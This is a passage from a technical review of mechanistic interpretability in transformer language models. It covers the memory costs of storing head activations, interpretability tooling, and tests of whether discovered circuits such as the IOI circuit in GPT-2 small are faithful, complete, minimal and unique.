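The memory saving is considerable. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096 that stores each number in two bytes, each head vector has 128 entries.

| Stored for all layers | Memory per token | Memory for 2,000 tokens |
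|---|---|---|
| Head vectors | 0.26 MB | 0.52 GB |
| Per-layer attention outputs | 0.26 MB | 0.52 GB |
| Full-width head outputs | 8.4 MB | 16.8 GB |
| Attention patterns | 4.1 MB at this length | 8.2 GB |
| A separate query, key and value input for every head | 25.2 MB | 50.3 GB |

Head outputs take 32 times as much memory as head vectors, because each contains 4,096 numbers instead of 128. For 2,000 tokens, they take more memory than the weights of a typical model of this shape, whose roughly seven billion parameters take up 14 GB. In GPT-2 small, the head outputs for the 14-token example take only about 6 MB at four bytes per number, so the difference hardly matters.

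Attention patterns grow with the square of the prompt's length, and fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing them. These kernels process the keys in blocks and keep two running totals for each query: the sum of the exponentiated scores, and the sum of the values weighted by those scores. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 3, 1 and 4, and values of 2, 6 and 1. After a first block of two tokens, the totals are 4 and $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 6 = 12$. After the third token they are 8 and 16, and their ratio gives a head vector of 2. The kernel never writes down the attention weights 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to prevent very large numbers.)

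A researcher who wants the attention pattern must save the queries and keys and recompute the pattern from them, or switch to a slower attention routine. Patching a head's output vector requires neither, because the kernel always produces that vector.

One exception is an optional fusion in vLLM that makes some attention kernels write their output directly in a format of eight or fewer bits, so the full-precision head vectors never reach memory. It typically increases speed by 3–7%. The fusion is off by default, and for latent attention the current version still writes an intermediate copy before rounding. The output matrix takes the rounded vectors as input, so a circuit for the deployed model should arguably use them anyway.

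In a model with gated attention, the gate acts after the attention kernel. If the head includes its gate, the vector to read or patch is the one that enters the output matrix, rather than the kernel's output.

### Why edges cost more

An edge intervention changes a head's contribution to one later component without changing its contribution to the others. These components all read from the same stored residual stream, so the program must build a separate input for the chosen one.

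Doing this for the query, key and value inputs of every head takes the 25.2 MB per token in the last row of the table, three times the memory needed to store all head outputs. Grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads per layer instead of 32 reduces the number of inputs per layer from 96 to 48. A program that patches edges during a forward pass can also build, use and discard the inputs one layer at a time, which takes 0.79 MB per token for each layer in the original example. Storing all the inputs for a later backward pass takes the full 25.2 MB.

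Head vectors can reduce the cost on the sender's side. The change along an edge is again $W_O^h(z'^h - z^h)$, so a program can store head vectors from the clean and the corrupted run and form a full-width difference only when it needs one. For attribution scores it doesn't need one at all. If $g$ is the gradient at the reader's input, then

$$\left(W_O^h (z'^h - z^h)\right)^\top g = (z'^h - z^h)^\top (W_O^{h\top} g)$$

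Each gradient shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 128 before the comparison. The reader's normalisation scale still has to be either frozen or recomputed.

TransformerLens, an interpretability library, applies the same reordering to MLP neurons, as shown in the code reproduced in its *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). If a user supplies a direction of interest, the library first multiplies the neurons' output weights by it. This avoids creating an array with one full-width vector per neuron, which would take an extremely large amount of GPU memory, according to the code's notes.

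### What the tools expose

TransformerLens suits head-level work on small models. Its cache stores head vectors as `z` and can also store head outputs as `result`. If a researcher didn't request the head outputs during the run, `compute_head_results` rebuilds them from the head vectors and the output matrix. It forms all the products before summing them, so it briefly needs far more memory than the head outputs themselves. In the 32-layer example, the products for a single layer take about 34 MB per token, or 67 GB for 2,000 tokens. A direct matrix multiplication would avoid this large temporary array.

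TransformerBridge, a newer part of the library, wraps Hugging Face models in a common interface with hooks on the query, key and value projections, the attention module and the MLP. Its older hook names require caution because TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* maps both `hook_resid_mid` (the residual stream after attention) and `hook_attn_out` (the attention output) to the same new hook. In a sequential model, these two tensors differ by the residual stream entering the layer. The page also maps `hook_result` to a tensor for the whole layer, although in the older interface it held one output per head.

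`compute_head_results` handles the second discrepancy by deleting any tensor that lacks a separate dimension for heads and recomputing the head outputs. A user can make similar checks by hand. The head outputs and bias should add up to the attention output, and adding that to the incoming stream should give the state before the MLP.

The library nnsight lets users read and change the inputs and outputs of a PyTorch model's existing modules. To get head vectors from a Llama model, a user can read the input to the attention output matrix and split it into equal pieces, one per head. This works on many architectures without rewriting the model, but the user has to know what each tensor contains.

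Serving engines give less access to activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that exposes the internal states of models running in vLLM. One of its three workers captures hidden states, another captures queries and keys, and the third steers the model by altering hidden states. None captures head vectors, which can't be computed from queries and keys alone. The example configuration selects 41 individual heads in an eight-billion-parameter model, but only to recompute where they attend and so detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.

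A developer could add a hook on the input to the output matrix, but Ko and colleagues note that ordinary PyTorch hooks run only in eager mode, where the program launches operations one at a time. By default, vLLM instead replays recorded sequences of GPU operations, and the plug-in builds its capture and steering into those recordings to keep them fast. The capture of head vectors would have to be built in the same way.

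| Tool | Residual stream | Head vectors | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Named hooks | Named hook | Named hook |
| nnsight | Outputs of the model's layers | Input to the output matrix, cut into heads | Only if the model's attention routine stores them |
| vLLM Hook | Ready-made capture and steering | Requires a new worker | Recomputed from saved queries and keys |

### Convenience and explanation

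Head vectors have some practical advantages because of how these programs run. They don't depend on whether a model has a state between attention and the MLP, or on when the engine adds a layer's output to the residual stream, and on several GPUs they are complete before any all-reduce. Storing them takes no more space than storing the attention outputs. These advantages are inferred from the code and the arithmetic. Circuit researchers usually choose heads for other reasons, because the outputs add up and each head has its own attention pattern.

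Using head vectors does not remove the difficulties of edge interventions and normalisation. These vectors also do not help researchers choose a corrupted prompt or decide what should replace a head's output in an ablation.

A tensor's presence in memory is also not evidence that the model uses it as a unit. Programs store head vectors because the next matrix multiplication takes them as input, and they normally store an MLP's hidden activations for the same reason. If being stored were a reason to treat heads as the natural parts of an algorithm, it would be an equally good reason to choose individual neurons, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them.

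## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

The IOI circuit is a claim that 26 attention heads, together with the intact MLPs, make GPT-2 small predict "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for such a claim: a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for it (completeness) and contain nothing else (minimality). In their measurements, the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour but omits some of what the model uses for it.

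### Three criteria

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact and every other head has its mean value over prompts with three unrelated names. $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model. Faithfulness is the distance between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so it recovers 87% of the logit difference.

A high recovery isn't enough, as Wang and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose a model computes the answer twice, in two separate circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either one works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. To detect the omission, one removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. Completeness requires that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

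$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. If $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. A circuit that passes for every $K$ therefore breaks in the same way as the model.

The 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to check every $K$. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences. They then searched greedily, repeatedly drawing ten heads at random from the circuit and removing the one with the largest effect. This produced sets on which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole logit difference. One of the sets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. These sets are evidence that the circuit is incomplete, but such mixtures are too hard to interpret to identify what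 is missing.

Minimality concerns unnecessary heads. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is needed because redundancy can hide a head's contribution. If a circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a head from $C_1$ has no effect until $C_2$ is gone.

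By this measure, every head in the IOI circuit contributes at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some barely reach that level. Removing backup name mover 9.0 or 11.9, after the other name movers and the negative heads have been removed, lowers the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the measure takes the absolute value of the change, a head also passes if removing it raises the score. For example, after heads 9.9 and 10.0 have been removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. This is a weak test, since a head passes if it has some effect in some damaged version of the circuit.

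Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit of 13 heads. It left out the backup and negative name movers and had fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so judged by faithfulness alone, it would be the better circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

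### Heads that take over

Completeness matters in a real model because of the backup name movers. Ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because heads that previously contributed a little become the main contributors and the negative name movers reduce the logit difference less. One of the negative name movers, head 10.7, even begins to increase it.

Researchers call such compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing. They did not test this, and they left open whether self-repair happens on other tasks.

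Self-repair makes it difficult to infer a head's role from ablating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and that a later head B adds nothing when A is intact but 2.8 when A is ablated. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by 0.2, ablating B doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 3. Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Path patching from A to the logits gives 3, because it holds B at its original output. That is a better estimate of what A normally contributes than the 0.2 from ablating A alone, but it overstates how much the logit difference would fall if A were removed.

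Normalisation can also compensate for a missing head, even if no other head changes its output. In the earlier example with vectors of length 3 and 4, removing one vector made the other a quarter larger after rescaling. Part of what looks like a backup mechanism may therefore be a side effect of rescaling.

Testing a whole circuit hides self-repair in a different way. When an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, any backup heads there can't take over, so a circuit that omits them can still appear faithful. Whether backup heads belong in the circuit depends on what it is supposed to explain. They matter more for predicting how the model responds to damage than for explaining how it answers an ordinary prompt.

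### The same circuit under other ablations

The 87% figure comes from one procedure. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes and scored each version by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When edges were ablated using the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This is troubling because this version of the test best matches the original claim. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of a mean lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the scores.

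The circuit also recovered more when the subject's name came first, as in "When John and Mary … John", than when it came second. Recovery rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. Such details might explain an inconsistency in their results. They report a recovery of 87%, but the table behind the minimality test gives the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, which would be a recovery of 74%.

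The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 5 and 2. Both average 3.5, so averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 83% and 200%, which average 142%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

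The example also shows that a perfect average can hide errors on every prompt. In the re-test, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are weak evidence about the circuit, because the score is a ratio that becomes enormous when the full model's difference is near zero. The wide middle range is more serious because it means the circuit often disagrees with the model on ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

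Two other circuits had similar problems. One, in a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Its scores fell sharply when the test limited the circuit to its specified token positions, which suggests that the heads do important work at tokens the circuit leaves out. The other, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the replaced activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The study that described this circuit set out to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part involved, so the result doesn't refute it.

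### A correct circuit for each ablation

Miller and colleagues used Tracr to test whether there is a true circuit to find, and therefore a true score that a better procedure could reveal. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm the transformer implements is known.

One of these programs outputs, at each token, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model has an edge from the input to a head in its second layer, and it uses that edge only for the position of each token, which is the same in every sequence. Replacing the contribution along the edge with its value from another sequence therefore changes nothing, so by this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information and makes the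 output wrong, so a test that uses zeros includes the edge in the circuit.

Both circuits are valid, but for different definitions of the task, which differ in whether knowing a token's position counts as part of it. Conmy and colleagues had judged ACDC and two other search methods against the circuit for zero ablation, although all three methods used or approximated replacement from another input. None recovered that circuit completely. When Miller and colleagues used versions of the methods that score edges and compared them with the circuit for replacement from another input, all three recovered it perfectly.

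They therefore recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, testing a circuit that specifies token positions by ablating at those positions, and describing the procedure precisely. The other choices often have no single right answer and depend on what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose the right name once a name is due. Even a perfect faithfulness score supports a claim about the circuit only for the task that the prompts and the ablation jointly define.

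### Testing what the heads are said to do

None of these scores depends on what the heads are supposed to compute. If Wang and colleagues had assigned the 26 heads different roles, the circuit would still recover 87%. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the roles. As Miller and colleagues describe it, an experimenter replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should leave the output unchanged.

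The full method makes such replacements inside and outside the circuit. It also treats the model as a tree with a separate branch for every path from input to output, so the same component can receive different replacements on different paths. This makes the test rigorous, but the number of paths often makes it impractical.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues is a simplified version of the idea. If the S-inhibition heads transmitted only the position of the name to avoid, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with different names in the same positions would not affect the answer. When Wang and colleagues made this replacement, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so position alone does not explain the heads' effect.

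Passing such a test means that whatever the explanation ignores is unimportant for the measured behaviour, but the explanation may still be uninformative. For example, the claim that a head depends on every detail of the prompt passes automatically, because the only replacement it allows is the original activation.

Correctly predicting a model's mistakes can also support an explanation. If GPT-2 small avoids "John" because the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, as a control, the error rate was only 0.4%.

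This result is stronger evidence that the model detects duplicates than it is for the particular list of heads. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't cover.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests to decide how good a score must be for a circuit to pass. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits.

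Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit beats the full model about as often as the full model beats the circuit. With $s$ for the task score, such as the logit difference, the requirement is

$$\left| P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

The test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly lower on nearly every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The result is best read together with a faithfulness score.

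The independence test ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained all the information relevant to the task, the ablated model's scores would be statistically independent of the full model's scores across prompts. Any dependence is a sign that the circuit is missing some of that information.

The minimality test is used to check whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this (10,000 times for IOI) to estimate how much removing a presumably irrelevant edge can change the score by chance. Removing an edge of the original circuit should change the score more than removing 90% of these random edges does. The circuit fails if the data show, after a correction for testing many edges, that even one of its edges does not meet this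 threshold.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (variable names in Python) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (a later year in the same century) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that every head in the IOI circuit contributes, because Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose which other heads to remove before testing each one. Shi and colleagues compared single edges of the circuit with random edges.

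Failing the equivalence or independence test is more informative than passing it. A circuit passes when the data don't contain enough evidence against it, which may only mean that there were too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real discrepancy.

More lenient tests compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the search found something real, even though the circuits are neither complete nor minimal.

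Another lenient test measures how much damage removing a circuit does. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. But on IOI and greater-than, ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacements came from matched corrupted prompts, though not when they were zeros. Since removing a part can do more damage than removing the whole, this measure is a poor guide to how much of the mechanism a circuit contains, and Shi and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

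### Models with known circuits

Tests on GPT-2 small can reveal flaws in a proposed circuit, but the true circuit is unknown, so the two can't be compared. Tracr models have known circuits but are less realistic, since most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural models to each contain a circuit chosen in advance. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

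The training compares the transformer with a second model that follows the intended algorithm. Each step of the algorithm is assigned a place in the transformer, such as a particular head. Training repeatedly takes two inputs and runs both models on the first, but with one step's value copied from a run on the second. In the transformer, the copied value is the activation at the place assigned to that step. The loss penalises the transformer when its output differs from the algorithm's.

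This method, interchange intervention training, leaves a loophole. Two unassigned heads could add $x$ and $-x$ to the output. They cancel out, so the model still gives the right answer and the assigned heads still behave as intended, but patching either of the two would change the output. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with an additional penalty:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M(b \text{ with } V \text{ from } s)\big)$$

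Here $b$ and $s$ are two inputs, $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$, and $V$ is an unassigned component. The penalty trains the model to give the same answer regardless of which input $V$'s activation comes from.

The resulting circuits also depend on the type of ablation. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with their outputs on another input, or with their mean outputs, had almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero did have an effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct or that zero ablation may be unreliable. The results for the Tracr program suggest a third explanation, that an unassigned component can still supply a constant the model needs, which zero ablation removes.

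Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 of the models by how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the others. ACDC did best overall, although EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly, but this may be due more to the models than to EAP, because the training had left them with very small gradients.

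Recovering these circuits is evidence that a method can find a mechanism when one exists. Each of these small models performs only one task, so larger models are a harder case. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the collection as a minimum standard, and expect a method that fails on it to fail on larger models too. The collection also doesn't test every choice of unit. In the IOI model, each step of the algorithm occupies a whole layer, so we can't use it to test whether a method would find the right head within a layer.

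### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In their benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues compare methods on ordinary models, without known circuits. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and for IOI it contains names that don't occur in the public data, so a circuit has to work on prompts other than those used to find it.

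The benchmark scores a series of circuits from each method instead of one circuit of a chosen size. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

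$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly, even when they favour it more than the full model does. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. If every circuit in a series had $f = 1.5$, CPR would be 1.5, better than the 1 for a perfect match, while CMD would be 0.5.

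Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. Circuits that are useless up to half of the edges would then get a CMD of 0.75, with 0.5 from the first half and 0.25 from the second. Random circuits get the same score on IOI in GPT-2 small.

The scores weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. A good CMD is therefore stronger evidence that a method ranks edges sensibly than that its smallest circuits, the ones a person might hope to understand, are faithful.

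The table gives some of the results. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. This column shows the probability that an edge in that circuit scores higher than one outside it, so higher values are better.

| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, easy ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
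| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Patching every edge separately measures each edge's effect exactly, but it did badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow. Like attribution methods, it also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on several edges together.

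The choice of ablation also affected EAP's score on IOI in GPT-2 small, which was 0.03 with values from matched prompts and 0.29 with means. The benchmark ablates with matched prompts, so the comparison favours methods that do the same.

Methods that select whole nodes, including heads, did poorly on CMD, partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or about 1.3% of the total, so including just one exceeds the limit for circuits restricted to 1% of edges or fewer. The poor results therefore don't show that heads are bad units for describing a mechanism.

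### Results from the shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another filtered out edges that had positive scores on one sample of prompts and negative scores on another. The third scored complete paths from input to output.

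Averaging gave the strongest CPR scores overall. On IOI in GPT-2 small it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Filtering edges gave especially good CMD scores (lower is better), such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Scoring paths worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly on the same task in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

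Whole nodes did much better on CPR than on CMD. Attribution patching of nodes with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method on multiple-choice questions in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama. In Llama it scored 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The method is evidently good at finding components that push the model towards the right answer, but its circuits don't closely match the model's behaviour.

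A method's two scores can't always describe the same circuits. Since CMD is the average distance of $f$ from 1, it can't be smaller than the distance of the average:

$$\text{CMD} \geq |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

A series of circuits with a CPR of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85, but EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two results must come from different selections of edges, presumably the most positive ones for CPR and the strongest of either sign for CMD. For IOI, selecting the most positive edges would leave out the negative name movers, while selecting the strongest of either sign would keep them.

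Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the best choice depends on the metric. The comparison is also incomplete, because the teams did not submit results for every model and task, and the organisers did not measure how much computation each method needs.

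## Whether a circuit is unique, stable and specific to its task

Wang and colleagues described two circuits for IOI, one with 13 heads and one with 26, and both reproduced most of the model's preference for the correct name. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unique. It also doesn't show that another set of prompts would lead to the same circuit, or that the circuit is specific to the task. Four studies from 2026 tested these properties directly.

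### Searching for a second circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task with different edges. They worked mainly with sheaves, their term for circuits whose edges matter causally for the task and can still perform it when every other edge contributes zero.

Their search builds on DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that the edge stays. Training adjusts the numbers so that few edges remain, the remaining edges perform the task, and the discarded edges fail at it. After finding a first sheaf $R$, Chen and colleagues searched again with an extra penalty on its edges:

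$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty against the other three aims. The penalty discourages reusing an edge but doesn't forbid it.

One sheaf for IOI has 1,158 edges and another has 1,289. Each gave the correct name the higher probability on every test prompt, but they share only 96 of the 2,351 edges that occur in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammatical agreement, pairs of sheaves reached at least 91% accuracy with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0%.

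Chen and colleagues call such overlaps close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and the IOI sheaves share about twice that many, which is still very few. But circuits that share few edges may still share many heads. A single head in layer 9 has 354 incoming edges, so two circuits could run through exactly the same heads without having an edge in common.

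Chen and colleagues also repeated the IOI search 20 times. The resulting sheaves had 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy on average, but only 11 edges occurred in all 20. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting values, the sheaves still shared only 20 edges. They conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 common edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, so something in the model evidently leads the searches to select these edges.

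### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that still worked and found a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain chose the correct name on 86.7% of prompts.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the logit of the correct answer. The chain includes no edge to the head's query or key input, so at "to" the head attends equally to all 14 tokens, with a weight of 1/14 each. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to would lower "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. This explanation is an inference from the graph and the head's known behaviour, but it would account for the high accuracy of such a small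 circuit. If it is right, the chain solves the task differently from the intact model.

Accuracy also makes the chain look better, because it depends only on which name has the higher logit. A logit difference of 0.01 therefore counts as much as the full model's 3.56.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the three edges are indispensable by excluding them all from the search. They could not find a circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy. They did find sparse circuits that worked well when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. They infer that the edges seem indispensable only if one treats IOI as a single task. But the correct answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either half by using position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. Success on these easier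 tasks is therefore weak evidence that a circuit can perform IOI without the three edges.

Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher after any one of the three edge cuts to the otherwise intact model, but fell to about 31% after any two. The first cut already breaks the chain, so losing the chain can't explain the drop after the second. The edges must also affect accuracy through other paths.

### One mechanism or many

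Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one valid realisation of the task among many. They do not consider circuit discovery worthless, but they think researchers should stop presenting a circuit as *the* mechanism. They also argue that the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

They support this view with a theorem. If the output is approximately a sum of contributions from edges, different subsets can have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do, and the number of subsets grows very quickly with the size of the model. The totals needn't match exactly. If the model's preferred token leads every other token by at least 3, shifting each logit by less than 1.5 can't change the answer. The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that edges have approximately linear effects. It shows that several subsets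 can produce the same answers, but not that the model uses more than one of them.

One could accept all of these findings and still expect one main mechanism, because the search finds edges that can perform the task, whereas an explanation should identify the edges the model actually uses. The best evidence for this view comes from removing the first IOI sheaf and keeping the rest of the model. Accuracy is then only 46%, even though all but 96 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges are still in place. If the second sheaf were an independent mechanism in the intact model, it should still perform the task. Either both sheaves depend on the 96 edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is removed.

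A second piece of evidence comes from Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when Chen and colleagues trained it only to get the IOI answer right, and 34% when they trained it to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They suggest that the stricter target retains edges unrelated to the task, but it could equally be excluding circuits that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

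Edge Pruning also weakens part of the reply, because it replaces discarded contributions with values from corrupted prompts, so the 6.4% can't be an effect of zero ablation. The choice of replacement still matters for other methods. ACDC's result depends on the order of its tests, and Chen and colleagues ran it with the heads of each layer in different orders. When they used values from another prompt as replacements, the runs shared 174 edges, about half of an average circuit. When they used zeros, the runs shared 302 edges, but this was only 14% of an average circuit because the circuits were much larger.

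It is well established that searches for a circuit that preserves the right answer can find several different ones. There is much less evidence that GPT-2 normally runs several independent mechanisms for IOI.

### The same components for every example

Li and Subramani asked whether a task has the same circuit from example to example (consistency) and whether that circuit differs from those of other tasks (specificity). Their six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard science questions from ARC. The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

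For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all attention heads and MLP blocks and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task circuit $S$ contains every component that occurs in at least half of the example circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If 21 of the 24 components in an example's circuit belong to the task circuit, the share is 88%. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as units.

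To measure specificity, they zeroed a task's circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. From this they subtracted the average drop on the same task after zeroing each of the other five circuits. A result near zero means the other tasks' circuits do about as much damage, on average, as the task's own.

They scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients with modified rules that hold attention patterns and normalisation scales constant.

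| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
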